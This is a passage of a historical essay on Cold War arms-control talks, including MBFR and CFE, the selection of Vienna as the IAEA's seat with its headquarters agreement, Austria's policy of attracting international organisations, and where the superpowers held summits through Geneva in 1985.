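| Warsaw Pact, by its own count | 805,000 | 105,000 |
| Warsaw Pact, by the Western count | more than 960,000 | more than 260,000 |

The two alliances were almost equal by the Eastern count and would make similar cuts, but by the Western count the East had to remove nearly three soldiers for each one that NATO removed. The disputed soldiers outnumbered NATO's entire cut. If both sides had instead reduced their ground troops by 17 per cent, NATO would have had about 657,000 soldiers and the East 797,000 by the Western count, and a treaty would have confirmed that Eastern lead of 140,000.

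Part of the gap may have come from different definitions. The West counted everyone in army uniform, while the East counted people who did work that normally belonged to ground forces. A uniformed conscript who built roads, for example, would appear in the Western total but perhaps not in the Eastern one. In 1978 the two sides exchanged more detailed figures, which showed that the largest differences were in the Soviet and Polish forces. An update in 1980 again left a gap of about 150,000. Western negotiators then asked for figures by division. Eastern negotiators suspected them of using the dispute to learn how the Warsaw Pact organised its armies, and the West could not promise that more detail would settle it.

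The Western count was also uncertain. In July 1973, three months before the formal talks opened, Sonnenfeldt and his colleague Philip Odeen warned Kissinger that the American data was "turning to jelly". The CIA had just found 70,000 and possibly 120,000 more Soviet ground troops than it had previously reported, according to their memorandum in *MBFR, September 1973–January 1977*, a collection of American records. An Eastern negotiator could have doubted the Western total in good faith, although later American estimates stayed well above the Eastern one. In August 1976 the CIA (1976) put the Warsaw Pact's ground troops in central Europe at 950,000.

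### Wasted time or a useful channel

The MBFR talks ended in February 1989 without a treaty. Lellouche and Paolini (1989), in *Conventional forces and arms limitation in Europe*, count more than 450 sessions over fifteen years without "the slightest tangible result". They grant that the subject was technically difficult but think the parties, especially the two superpowers, preferred to keep Europe stable by leaving their forces where they were.

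The superpowers' motives support this explanation. The Soviet Union had joined the talks to get the CSCE, and it had its conference by 1975. The United States wanted a reason to delay withdrawals from West Germany, and Brady notes that the pressure for them seemed to have subsided by 1981. Neither government needed a treaty for these purposes. The Americans benefited from talks that went on without a result, since they could cite the ongoing negotiation as a reason not to cut their forces unilaterally.

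In July 1977 the Heritage Foundation called the gap between the positions unbridgeable and doubted that the talks were worth continuing. But in June 1978 the Eastern side accepted the common ceiling of 700,000, provided that the West accepted its troop figures. In 1980 it said it could discuss procedures to ensure that withdrawn forces did not return, and it apparently dropped its demand for national ceilings. The West had also reduced its request to the withdrawal of 30,000 Soviet soldiers in the first phase, in return for 13,000 Americans.

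These concessions are the best evidence that the talks were useful as a channel of communication. The delegations kept meeting weekly after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, when President Jimmy Carter stopped seeking ratification of the second SALT treaty. At the talks, the Warsaw Pact also supplied figures for its troops, which it had not done before 1976. Brady saw no agreement in sight but warned against assuming that the talks had outlived their usefulness.

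The contacts were real, but the figures had less lasting value because they covered soldiers, while the treaty that followed limited weapons. The Warsaw Pact insisted on secrecy until January 1989, when it published its first comprehensive list of its weapons, days before MBFR ended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data*.

### A treaty in twenty months

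The talks on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) opened in Vienna in March 1989, a month after MBFR closed. The resulting treaty, signed in Paris in November 1990, limited the tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that states could keep in Europe. CFE had the same host as MBFR and met in the same palace, so a better site cannot explain its success.

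They too began with a quarrel over numbers. The Warsaw Pact reported having 59,470 tanks, about 8,000 more than NATO had estimated, but it put NATO's total at 30,690, while NATO counted 16,424. Air & Space Forces Magazine described the discrepancy as a major obstacle. American officials were more hopeful and judged the Eastern figures to be "in the right ballpark", according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*. A disagreement about data could therefore delay a treaty, but governments that wanted one could get past it.

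The most important change was in Moscow. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, needed money for his economic reforms, and the armed forces and arms industry were absorbing much of it. Jonas Kaiser makes this point in Hechenblaikner and Brait's *Freedom and Security*, a history of the CSCE meeting in Vienna that prepared the new talks. Kaiser also stresses that the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections at a conference in Stockholm in 1986. In the MBFR talks, the Eastern side had argued that satellites were enough and that negotiated inspections were an excuse for spying.

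In December 1987 the superpowers agreed to scrap their land-based intermediate-range nuclear missiles. After that, the Warsaw Pact's superiority in tanks and artillery worried Western governments more, especially West Germany's, so they too wanted an agreement on conventional forces. During 1989 communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, and the Soviet Union could no longer count on keeping its troops there.

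The new talks also covered Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals, including Hungary and the western Soviet Union, and France took part. West Germany had long worried that a narrower agreement would turn its territory into a special zone. Because the new talks dealt with limits on weapons, negotiators no longer had to agree on who counted as a soldier, although they still argued about equipment in storage.

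### The neutrals ask for a voice

The neutral and non-aligned states had a better opportunity to join these talks than in 1973. From November 1986 the 35 CSCE states were meeting in Vienna, partly to decide how to negotiate on conventional forces. The neutrals were among these states, and decisions required consensus. But the neutrals could not agree whether they wanted to take part in disarmament talks at all.

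Sweden, Finland and Yugoslavia wanted to join the troop-reduction talks. The Yugoslavs warned their partners that without early preparation they could face a fait accompli. Kai Habel, writing in Hechenblaikner and Brait, shows from Swiss, Swedish and Austrian archives that Switzerland was firmly opposed. The neutrals regarded their armies as purely defensive and as the means of protecting their neutrality. If they joined the negotiations, the alliances could ask them to cut those armies, but staying out would leave them with no influence on an agreement that affected their own security.

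Austria's foreign ministry wanted to take part in the talks but doubted that the alliances would allow it. Officials considered a "concentric circles" arrangement, in which alliance members would negotiate reductions while the neutrals observed. They decided not to present an Austrian proposal at first, so that Austria could still mediate later.

In March 1987 Sweden circulated a draft that provided for neutral participation, and the Swiss rejected parts of it. At a meeting in Limassol, Cyprus, that May, they proposed a compromise in which the 23 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact would negotiate by themselves, but a formal link to the CSCE would allow the other states to be informed and consulted.

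The alliances were already moving towards something similar. The United States wanted separate talks among the 23, and the Soviet bloc no longer insisted on including all 35 states. France wanted all 35 to take part, partly to offset its isolation within NATO. In June 1987 the NATO foreign ministers settled on talks among the 23 within the CSCE framework. By then all the neutrals seemed to have accepted the idea of a link, and in March 1988 they set out terms for it in a non-paper, an unofficial draft that did not bind them. Habel concludes that the group was always too divided to challenge the two blocs on this question.

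In March 1989 two sets of talks opened in separate rooms of the Hofburg. Austrian diplomats took part in the talks among all the CSCE states, which covered measures such as advance notice of military manoeuvres. They did not take part in the other talks, where the 23 discussed how many tanks to destroy. The neutrals had, however, obtained at least two meetings in each negotiating round at which the 23 would report and the other twelve states could ask questions and comment.

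## Why the International Atomic Energy Agency went to Vienna

The delegations to SALT and the troop-reduction talks could adjourn and agree to meet in another city, even after years in Vienna. The IAEA, which has had its seat in Vienna since 1957, cannot move so easily. Its employees bring their families and pay into pension funds. It keeps archives and may run its own laboratories, and member governments maintain permanent missions to it. Its statute also requires the General Conference of all members to meet at headquarters every year unless the Conference decides otherwise.

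Agency staff also need different legal protection than negotiators do. A negotiator's government can retaliate if the host mistreats its diplomats, but an agency official works for all the members and may come from a country with which the host has no relations. Without special immunities for staff, the host could use its police, courts and tax inspectors to put pressure on the agency. Governments choosing a permanent seat therefore have to judge how the host will behave for decades, and in early 1956 Austria had been neutral for only a few months.

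### Vienna, Geneva or New York

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. He wanted the nuclear powers to hand over part of their fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that fuel bombs and reactors, for peaceful use. Twelve countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and India, negotiated a draft statute in Washington in the spring of 1956. They planned a larger conference in New York that September to adopt it.

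Austria's neutrality was a main reason Soviet officials first suggested Vienna as the agency's seat, according to the historians Knoll and Röhrlich in *Neutral Austria as the Site of International Organizations* (2024). But Moscow would also have accepted Geneva.

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, wanted the new agency based in the United States. On 30 March 1956 one of its members, Willard Libby, told his colleagues that the State Department was already considering sites and that the commission should argue for New York City, according to the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Agenda Planning Session* (1956). At a meeting on 4 April, an official named Hall recommended the United States, with Geneva as second choice, according to a summary written the same day by the commission's secretary (McCool, 1956). The commissioners agreed and asked for a letter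 to the State Department in favour of an American seat, according to the minutes of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission.

The United States could influence the agency without hosting its headquarters. James Wadsworth, who led the American delegation at the twelve-nation talks, expected at least 13 of the 23 members of the agency's Board of Governors to work with Washington. His confidential *Report of the Chairman United States Delegation to the Working Level Meeting* of 26 April (Wadsworth, 1956) described the likely majority as pro-Western on all important political and technical decisions. With such a board likely, putting the headquarters abroad was a smaller concession than the commissioners may have thought.

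### The Austrian case in Washington

In May 1956 Karl Gruber, Austria's ambassador in Washington and a former foreign minister, asked to see Secretary of State Dulles about the agency. Dulles was about to leave town, so Gruber got an appointment with Robert Murphy, the deputy under secretary, for the afternoon of 25 May. C. Burke Elbrick of the State Department's European bureau briefed Murphy on 24 May.

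The Austrians had been asking UN members for support since March. Elbrick (1956), in *Austrian Interest in Selection of Vienna as Permanent Site for IAEA*, counted the Soviet bloc, India and other Asian and African states, and many West European countries among their backers. The Latin Americans were apparently waiting to follow the United States. Vienna was "far in the lead", and Geneva was the only other city anyone had mentioned favourably.

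Elbrick expected Gruber to make six points. Gruber would first argue that Austria was neutral only in military matters. Austrians had shown their attachment to the West in national elections, most recently on 13 May. Austria belonged to the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which had grown out of American aid to Western Europe, and had joined the Council of Europe the month before despite charges that this was inconsistent with neutrality.

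Gruber would argue from this that the United States should show it still regarded Austria as part of the Western world. Washington had invested over a billion dollars in the country since the war, and an international agency in Vienna might even help preserve Austrian independence.

He would also argue that supporting Vienna made tactical sense for the United States. Most of the countries concerned wanted Vienna, so American support would speed up agreement and win goodwill. It would also let Washington save its firm disagreements with the Soviets and Indians for more troublesome questions, such as the agency's proposed controls on nuclear material, some of which the Indians were resisting.

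The fourth argument, which was close to a warning, was that Austrians would not understand American opposition and that the Soviets would present it as proof that the West had abandoned Austria and the East had adopted it. This was perhaps the most effective of the six arguments, because it made Soviet support for Vienna a reason for the Americans to support the city too.

The fifth point was that Austria belonged to the United Nations and Switzerland did not. Membership had some symbolic importance for an agency that would report to the UN, but Swiss delegates still took part in the New York conference on the statute. The last point was that Austria would do everything it could to provide whatever facilities the agency wanted. Gruber could add that Vienna was inexpensive and accessible and had a long scientific tradition. Elbrick noted that others thought Geneva had better technical facilities.

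Elbrick advised Murphy to acknowledge that many of these points were valid and to promise to discuss the matter with Dulles. This was not a commitment, but Elbrick thought opposing Vienna would do considerable political damage and probably fail anyway.

The supporters of Vienna prevailed in the State Department, although the Eisenhower administration had refused to hold a summit there in 1955, partly to avoid raising the standing of Austrian neutrality. British officials had feared that Austria would drift from neutrality into non-alignment. By 1956, however, as Knoll and Röhrlich explain, American officials thought it risky to deny the Austrians support that the Soviet Union was ready to give. Soviet officials thus backed Vienna because they valued Austria's neutrality, while American officials backed it to keep a politically Western country from loosening its ties to the West.

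The agency expected to store large quantities of nuclear material, and the American government also feared that a stockpile in Austria could give the Soviet Union a pretext to invade. The Austrians answered that the agency could store the material away from its headquarters. By contrast, David Fischer, who helped negotiate the statute and later worked for the agency, writes in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that the expected stockpile was a reason to choose a neutral site on the frontier between East and West. The large stockpile never came to Vienna, so neither view was tested.

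### The Hungarian uprising

Vienna, Copenhagen and Rio de Janeiro were among the candidates for the agency's seat when the conference on its statute opened in New York on 20 September 1956. The delegates formally left the recommendation on a seat to a preparatory commission, but they passed a resolution in favour of Vienna. They approved the statute on 23 October, the day an uprising began in Hungary, Austria's eastern neighbour.

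On 28 October Austria appealed to Moscow to help end the fighting in Hungary, according to its delegate's speech in the records of the United Nations General Assembly. Soviet troops crushed the uprising in November. Some 180,000 Hungarians fled to Austria, according to Austria in USA. The Austrian government feared that its reception of the refugees looked pro-Western and that the Soviet Union would withdraw its support for Vienna as the agency's seat. The final decision was still a year away, so Moscow had time to change its mind.

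Knoll and Röhrlich find that the agreement on Vienna had been stable since the summer of 1956 and survived the Hungarian crisis. Soviet leaders would have gained little by reopening the question, since the obvious alternative was Geneva, and Switzerland was at least as Western in its politics. The episode shows that a host could seriously offend one of the Cold War rivals and remain acceptable to it.

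In October 1957 the agency's first General Conference, chaired by Gruber in a Vienna concert hall, approved the city as the agency's seat. Neutrality mattered less to the delegates when they chose the agency's head. Many delegations had understood that the first Director General would be a scientist from a neutral country, and had mentioned Harry Brynielsson, who ran Sweden's atomic energy company. The United States instead put forward Sterling Cole, a Republican congressman. The Soviet delegation recorded its preference for a neutral candidate but did not insist on a vote. According to Fischer, this was apparently in exchange for a Czechoslovak ambassador becoming the first chairman of the Board.

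### The headquarters agreement

A headquarters agreement is the treaty between an international organisation and its host state. The IAEA's General Conference took up its agreement with Austria on 23 October 1957, and the resolution *Headquarters Agreement* (1957) welcomed the end of the negotiations. Cole and the Austrian foreign minister, Leopold Figl, signed the treaty on 11 December, and it took effect the following March.

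The *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Republic of Austria* (1957) gives the agency permanent use of its headquarters. Austrian officials may not enter on duty, and no one may serve court papers or seize property there, without the Director General's consent. Austrian law applies inside the buildings, but the agency may issue regulations where its work requires them, and these override conflicting Austrian law. If the two sides disagree about whether a regulation is valid, it stands until arbitrators decide.

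| Subject | What Austria granted | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on the agency | The agency and its property are exempt | Landlords still pay tax on property they rent to it |
| Taxes on staff | Officials pay no tax on their salaries | Austrian employees still pay tax on other income unless international law exempts them |
| Imports | The agency pays no customs duty on official goods; officials may import furniture and one car every four years | The agency needs Austria's agreement on the terms before it resells its duty-free goods |
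| Communications | Freedom from censorship and interception; use of codes and sealed bags | None |
| Police | Protection at the boundaries, and inside if the Director General asks | The agency must not shelter people avoiding arrest |
| Public services | Priority equal to that of essential government offices | The agency pays, at the lowest government rates where Austria controls the price |

Austria could promise that its own services would not intercept the agency's messages, but it could hardly guarantee the same of the CIA or the KGB. Finland was in the same position during SALT.

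The rules on entry took away Austria's power to keep delegations out, which conference hosts and conveners often have. Austria must admit delegates, staff and their families, observers from non-member states, journalists whom the agency accredits and other people whom it invites on official business. Visas are free, and Austria must issue them as promptly as possible. These rules apply whether or not Austria has diplomatic relations with the country concerned, so it cannot exclude a delegation by refusing to recognise its government. By contrast, the alliances argued for weeks in 1973 about whom to invite to Vienna for the troop-reduction talks.

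Austria also cannot easily expel agency officials. If the police suspect a junior official of spying, they cannot search her office without the Director General's consent, and Austria cannot expel her for anything she does in her official capacity. If the authorities believe she has abused her right of residence, the foreign minister must consult the Director General before approving proceedings against her, and the Director General may appear on her behalf. Senior officials have the same protection as diplomats of similar rank.

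Austria also promised the agency most-favoured terms, so if it gives another intergovernmental organisation better conditions, it must offer them to the IAEA as well. This protected the agency from falling behind later arrivals, but it made concessions to newcomers more burdensome for Austria, which could have to extend them to the IAEA too.

The agency's strongest protection is in the rules for ending the arrangement. The headquarters stays in Austria unless the agency decides to move it. The treaty ends only if both sides consent or the agency leaves, so Austria has no right to evict it by giving notice. Even security precautions that affect the agreement must be settled with the agency. Disputes that negotiation cannot resolve go to three arbitrators, one picked by each side and the third chosen by those two. If they cannot agree within six months, either side may ask the president of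 the International Court of Justice to choose.

Under the agreement, Austria bears no international responsibility for what the agency or its officials do, beyond its responsibility as a member. This mattered to a neutral state because other governments could not treat the agency's decisions as Austrian acts. But the agreement gave Austria no special vote in those decisions, so any influence it gained from hosting was informal.

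### How much neutrality explains

Knoll and Röhrlich conclude from Austrian and UN records that neutrality was only one of several factors that brought the international organisations to Vienna. They also find that Austrians have come to rate it much higher than the other governments did at the time. Many Austrians believe that neutrality brought the organisations there, and a guide on an official tour of the city's UN complex gave Knoll and Röhrlich the same explanation.

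The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) moved its headquarters from Geneva to Vienna in 1965. Both cities were in neutral countries, so neutrality cannot explain the move. Switzerland had refused OPEC and its staff the privileges it gave to other organisations, and Austria, which had experience from its agreement with the IAEA, made a much better offer. In the early 1980s, Austrian foreign ministry officials listed Austria's active neutrality policy among OPEC's reasons for coming, along with its transport links, the expected privileges, the nearness of the IAEA and other advantages over Geneva.

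The choice of Vienna to host the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which promotes industry in developing countries, is stronger evidence against the usual story. In December 1966 Vienna beat New York, Geneva, Athens, Istanbul, Nairobi and Paris in the vote for UNIDO's headquarters. Austria's application mentioned neutrality, but it also presented the country's industrialisation as useful experience. Austrian diplomats then lobbied heavily in Europe and the developing world, where they stressed common political interests rather than neutrality. Austria also offered to pay the full cost of building a UN headquarters in Vienna. Ministers knew this would be expensive, but they hoped it would bring business to Austrian firms, more tourism and a higher profile abroad.

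Four of UNIDO's six other candidate cities were in NATO countries, so being in an alliance evidently did not disqualify a city from hosting an industrial development body. The IAEA, by contrast, would inspect nuclear sites and perhaps hold fissile material, and both superpowers had to trust it. Among the 1956 candidates, Copenhagen was in a NATO country and Rio de Janeiro was in a country closely partnered with the United States. Neither became a serious rival, and the contest came down to two cities in neutral countries.

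Neutrality therefore probably narrowed the IAEA's choice of host city without deciding it. The choice between Vienna and Geneva depended on Austria's lobbying, its UN membership and the American wish to keep Austria attached to the West. Knoll and Röhrlich acknowledge part of this when they note that choosing Vienna avoided a contest between Eastern and Western candidates and made travel easier for both sides.

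### Austria's policy of attracting organisations

From the start, Raab's government had seen the IAEA agreement as a possible model for agreements with other organizations. Austrians call the policy of attracting international organizations *Amtssitzpolitik*, or host-state policy. In June 1966 the cabinet set up a working group to bring in more conferences and headquarters, and both major parties supported the aim.

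The IAEA spent its first two decades in the Grand Hotel on Vienna's Ringstrasse. In 1967 Austria offered it and UNIDO a permanent home in the Donaupark, a site of 160,000 square metres by the Danube, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Permanent Headquarters in the Donaupark*. The IAEA's *New Headquarters Beside the Danube* reports that the Board accepted unanimously that June and expected to move by the early 1970s. The new complex, the Vienna International Centre, did not open until August 1979, and Austria charged a rent of one schilling a year. To make full use of the buildings, the United Nations moved other units there from New York and Geneva, according to the United Nations Office at Vienna's *History of the Vienna International Centre*.

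Austrian politicians often defended the expense on grounds of security. Heinz Haymerle, a senior foreign ministry official, later said at a private lunch in Vienna that the government had wanted the IAEA so badly because only Mexico had noticed when Nazi Germany annexed Austria in 1938. With an international organisation in Vienna, he said, the world would notice if it happened again. At the opening of the new complex, Bruno Kreisky, by then chancellor, said that a UN headquarters would do more for Austria's security than a large army and would cost less.

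The argument has some logic, since an attacker would have to deal with the governments whose officials worked in the city. But Knoll and Röhrlich regard it mainly as a way of winning support for the policy at home. The argument became prominent in the early 1980s, when the opposition attacked the cost of a conference centre beside the UN buildings and launched a popular petition against it. Kreisky's party responded with a leaflet in which it called the centre a security factor. Austrians had already seen that organisations could also attract danger when terrorists stormed OPEC's Vienna headquarters in December 1975, took hostages and killed three people.

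The presence of international officials did not always please their hosts either. In 1970 Austrian television broadcast a satirical programme that portrayed the IAEA as organising pointless conferences and cocktail parties. According to the University of Vienna's *Austria and the IAEA*, the agency's Director General, the Swedish physicist Sigvard Eklund, tried to stop a repeat and complained to Waldheim, then foreign minister, but the programme was shown again.

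The policy nevertheless lasted. In *The Development of Austria's Amtssitzpolitik (Host State Policy) in the Second Republic*, Klausnitzer (2024) counts 52 international organisations and institutions in and around Vienna. He also asked 14 experts what had shaped the policy over time. They judged that values and principles had mattered more in the early decades, and that economic benefits and competition from other cities had gained the most influence since. Their opinions are consistent with the archival evidence on UNIDO and OPEC, though the opinions of a small panel cannot establish causes.

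### A seat for a test-ban organisation

Soon after the IAEA moved in, the nuclear powers chose Vienna for a second body. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were negotiating in Geneva on a ban on nuclear tests, which would need an organisation to check compliance. On 20 July 1959 their diplomats asked the Austrian government whether it would agree in principle to host the headquarters. *A-Test Ban Body* (1959), in the New Zealand newspaper Press, reported that Kreisky, the new foreign minister, had announced that it would. Austria had campaigned for months in 1956 to host the IAEA, but this time the three powers approached Austria. The historian Martin Kofler records that the Kremlin, which held up Austria's neutrality as a model, also suggested moving the United Nations headquarters to Vienna.

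Western officials in Geneva cautioned that agreement on a site was only a procedural step towards a treaty, and the three governments did find it much harder to agree on what inspectors could inspect. The treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but still allowed them underground, and it created no control organisation.

Vienna eventually got its test-ban organisation after the UN General Assembly approved a comprehensive test-ban treaty in 1996. The organisation's preparatory commission is in the Vienna International Centre, alongside the IAEA. The Cold War had ended by then and Austria had joined the European Union, so the host's neutrality mattered less than it had in 1959. Vienna now had other advantages, including the many nuclear specialists already working in the building and a government with four decades of experience as a host.

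## How the superpowers chose summit sites, 1955 to 1989

The IAEA has kept its seat since 1957, but the superpowers had to agree on a site for each summit, a meeting in person between the American president and the Soviet leader. In July 1985 Kenneth Adelman, director of the American Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote a paper for Ronald Reagan on the lessons of past summits. In the paper, held in the Reagan Library's *Briefing Material for President Reagan-Gorbachev Meeting* (1985), Adelman counted eleven summits since the Second World War, two of them four-power meetings with Britain and France. Six more followed by the end of 1989, for a total of seventeen.

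| Date | Place | Leaders | Whose territory | First meeting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1955 | Geneva | Eisenhower, Bulganin and Khrushchev (four-power) | Neutral | Yes |
| September 1959 | Washington and Camp David | Eisenhower and Khrushchev | American | No |
| May 1960 | Paris | Eisenhower and Khrushchev (four-power) | American ally | No |
| June 1961 | Vienna | Kennedy and Khrushchev | Neutral | Yes |
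| June 1967 | Glassboro, New Jersey | Johnson and Kosygin | American | Yes |
| May 1972 | Moscow | Nixon and Brezhnev | Soviet | Yes |
| June 1973 | Washington and California | Nixon and Brezhnev | American | No |
| June – July 1974 | Moscow and Crimea | Nixon and Brezhnev | Soviet | No |
| November 1974 | Vladivostok | Ford and Brezhnev | Soviet | Yes |
| July – August 1975 | Helsinki | Ford and Brezhnev | Neutral | No |
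| June 1979 | Vienna | Carter and Brezhnev | Neutral | Yes |
| November 1985 | Geneva | Reagan and Gorbachev | Neutral | Yes |
| October 1986 | Reykjavik | Reagan and Gorbachev | American ally | No |
| December 1987 | Washington | Reagan and Gorbachev | American | No |
| May – June 1988 | Moscow | Reagan and Gorbachev | Soviet | No |
| December 1988 | New York | Reagan and Gorbachev | American | No |
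| December 1989 | Malta | Bush and Gorbachev | Non-aligned | Yes, with Bush as president |

American and Soviet leaders met seventeen times. Nine of the meetings were on home territory, five in the United States and four in the Soviet Union. Six were in neutral or non-aligned states and two were in NATO countries, but none were in a country allied to Moscow. The total includes the 1967 Glassboro meeting, which some definitions of a summit would exclude because Alexei Kosygin headed the Soviet government while Leonid Brezhnev led the party. Without Glassboro there were sixteen summits, eight of them on home territory.

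### First meetings and bad times

One might expect rivals to choose neutral sites for first meetings and in times of tension, and to visit each other's capitals once relations are steadier. The list supports this for first meetings, five of the eight having taken place on neutral or non-aligned ground, compared with one of the nine later meetings. The later one was in Helsinki, where Ford and Brezhnev had both come to sign the Final Act.

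Traveling to the rival's capital looks most like a concession when it is for a first meeting. When Kissinger first mentioned a summit to Dobrynin in 1970, he concluded that Moscow wanted concessions in advance and that "the more eager we appeared, the higher would be the price" (quoted in Adelman). Once visits have begun, each calls for a return visit, so the leaders can take turns.

The three first meetings between leaders that took place in the United States or the Soviet Union each had a particular cause. Nixon went to Moscow in 1972 to sign the SALT agreements. Ford stopped in Vladivostok in 1974 on his way home from Japan and South Korea. Kosygin had come to New York for a United Nations session on the Middle East war. He would not go to Washington and Johnson would not go to New York, so they met at a college roughly halfway between.

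The evidence that the superpowers chose neutral sites in bad times is much weaker. Adelman considered July 1955, when the leaders met in neutral Geneva, one of the most favourable moments for a summit because the Soviet Union had just agreed to leave Austria. He named three unfavourable moments. The Paris summit of 1960 opened two weeks after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and it collapsed after a day. The Vienna summit of 1961 followed the failed American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba, and Nixon went to Moscow in 1974 a month before he resigned. Of these three host cities, only Vienna was neutral, so tension alone was not enough to make the leaders choose neutral ground.

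The superpowers seem to have met on home territory more often when their relations were steadier. Seven of the nine summits held in the United States or the Soviet Union took place in two short periods, 1972 to 1974 and 1987 to 1988, when the two governments were concluding agreements and exchanging visits.

### Vienna in 1955, 1961 and 1979

In 1955 the Soviet government proposed Vienna for the first summit. Washington refused, partly because it did not want Austria's new neutrality to attract other countries, as Knoll and Röhrlich write in *Neutral Austria as the Site of International Organizations*. The obvious concern was West Germany, which had joined NATO in May. Three years earlier Stalin had offered to let Germany reunite if it stayed out of alliances, and a summit in Vienna would have drawn German voters' attention to a similar bargain. Soviet troops were also still in eastern Austria,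 because the occupying powers had until October to withdraw.

The Americans accepted Geneva, so they did not object to neutral sites in general. Swiss neutrality was long established and did not come from a recent deal with Moscow.

The Swiss were not entirely neutral hosts. According to a 2022 article in the Zurich newspaper NZZ, based on Swiss archives, the Swiss federal prosecutor's office had the Soviet delegation's telephone lines tapped, while Eisenhower's bodyguards searched the rooms for hidden microphones. The four governments discussed German reunification, disarmament and contacts between East and West, but reached no binding agreement.

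By 1961 Washington no longer objected to Vienna. Kennedy was already going to Paris to see Charles de Gaulle, so a European city suited him. He and Khrushchev talked at the American ambassador's residence on the first day and at the Soviet embassy on the second. The Austrian president, Adolf Schärf, gave them dinner at Schönbrunn, the former imperial summer palace.

The Vienna summit was a failure for Kennedy, who had hoped to convince Khrushchev that the United States would defend its position in Berlin. Adelman argues that Khrushchev came away underestimating American determination, and that the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis followed. Khrushchev had been threatening the Western position in Berlin since 1958, so the meeting can only partly explain these crises. But Kennedy said he was shaken by Khrushchev's bullying, and within seven weeks he had called up reserves and asked Congress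 for more defence money. The neutral site put the two men on an equal footing as visitors, but it did not help Kennedy in the talks.

The 1979 summit was also Carter and Brezhnev's first meeting, but distance probably mattered more than etiquette in the choice of site. American presidents had gone to the Soviet Union twice in 1974, so it was Brezhnev's turn to visit Washington. He was 72 and too ill for the journey, and Carter agreed to meet in Vienna. American and Soviet negotiators had already completed most of the SALT II treaty, which the leaders signed there on 18 June. American officials still considered it the Soviet leader's turn to visit, and six years later they invited Gorbachev to Washington.

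### From Washington to Geneva, 1985

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, and Reagan invited him that month to visit Washington at his "earliest convenient opportunity". Gorbachev welcomed the idea of a meeting but asked to discuss the place and time later.

On 13 May the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, reported in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs* that Soviet staff had been asking about a meeting in Moscow or a third country. Secretary of State George Shultz wanted to discuss a summit with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, when they met soon in Vienna. McFarlane advised against raising the subject first because it would make the Americans look overly anxious. Reagan agreed, writing that he did not want to appear to be "begging for a meeting" and adding, "It's our turn."

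Gromyko raised the summit himself when he and Shultz spoke without their aides. The fullest account is in Shultz's memoirs, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Talking Points for Secretary of State Shultz* (1985). Gromyko said that Reagan would be welcome in Moscow. Shultz replied that it was Washington's turn, because the most recent summits had been in Moscow, Vladivostok, Helsinki and Vienna. Gromyko said Washington was out of the question and demanded a third country in Europe. When Shultz asked whether he was suggesting Geneva, Gromyko growled, "If you say Geneva, I'll have to say Helsinki."

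When Shultz returned, Reagan was still hesitant and suggested that they not appear too eager. Shultz told him that many people in his administration did not want a summit at all and that he had to make up his mind.

In a letter that Dobrynin delivered in June, Gorbachev acknowledged that Reagan had reasons to prefer the United States but wrote that the present state of relations made this "unrealistic". Shultz concluded in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan* that a European site was now under consideration and that Moscow understood Washington would not accept Helsinki or Vienna. He did not explain the objection. Reagan had attacked both the Helsinki Final Act and SALT II, and he may not have wanted to meet where his predecessors had signed them.

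Geneva was the remaining option, and on 1 July Dobrynin handed Shultz a statement accepting it and proposing 19 and 20 November, according to the Office of the Historian. Shultz announced the meeting two days later. Each side had given up its own capital, and the Soviets had also given up Helsinki. American documents show that Washington pressed for a meeting on its own soil until June, although NZZ writes that neither side would consider meeting in the United States or the Soviet Union.

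The Swiss learned of the plan after the superpowers had chosen the city and date. On 1 July their ambassador in Washington, Klaus Jacobi, cabled that he had heard in confidence that an American request would arrive the next day. The Swiss government had about a day to consider the request, and agreed on 3 July.

### What the Swiss provided

The first White House team, fifteen people, reached Geneva on 1 August. Ronald Flack, the deputy head of the American mission there, worked with them, the Soviet mission and the Swiss on the arrangements. In an interview in ADST's *Taking the Chill Off the Cold War* (2015), he recalls that a colleague in Washington called Switzerland "the nicest police state in the world". The Swiss were strict and efficient, and he thought they were good to deal with.

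Their preparations, as NZZ describes them from the archives, were large for a meeting of two days:

- 2,000 soldiers and 1,500 police officers guarded the summit.
- The state telephone company laid 2,100 kilometres of extra cable, and 3,500 journalists registered.
- Officials estimated the total cost at three million francs, and the rent for Fleur d'Eau, a lakeside villa used for the talks, came to 240,000 francs.

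The Swiss chief of protocol, Johannes Manz, also had to find lodgings for the leaders. Gorbachev quickly chose a house at the Soviet mission. The Americans wanted the château of Bellerive, which was awkward to reach by road. The Swiss pressed them to take the Maison de Saussure, where Eisenhower had stayed in 1955, until they agreed. Meanwhile, Manz was receiving proposals for all kinds of parallel events, and the Libyan ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, demanded an audience with both leaders.

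Kurt Furgler, who held Switzerland's rotating presidency in 1985, wanted to receive Reagan and Gorbachev at the federal parliament building in Bern. His aides talked him out of it, according to two Swiss participants cited in Reichen's *Als Gorbatschow in Genf Reagan zum historischen Gipfel traf* (2022). A host had to be generous without being intrusive, and Furgler had to stay completely out of the American-Soviet talks.

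Swiss President Kurt Furgler received Reagan and Gorbachev separately on the afternoon of 18 November 1985, in a villa borrowed from a Geneva banking family. Reagan told him that Switzerland shared America's philosophy and its ideals of individual freedom and free trade. Furgler told Gorbachev that the choice of Geneva was proof of his trust in neutral Switzerland, and reminded him that Lenin had once lived there.

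Hosting carried some risk to Switzerland's reputation for neutrality. Before the summit, Soviet state television broadcast a cut and partly distorted version of an interview with Furgler, which gave the impression that Switzerland supported Soviet positions.

### Taking turns as host

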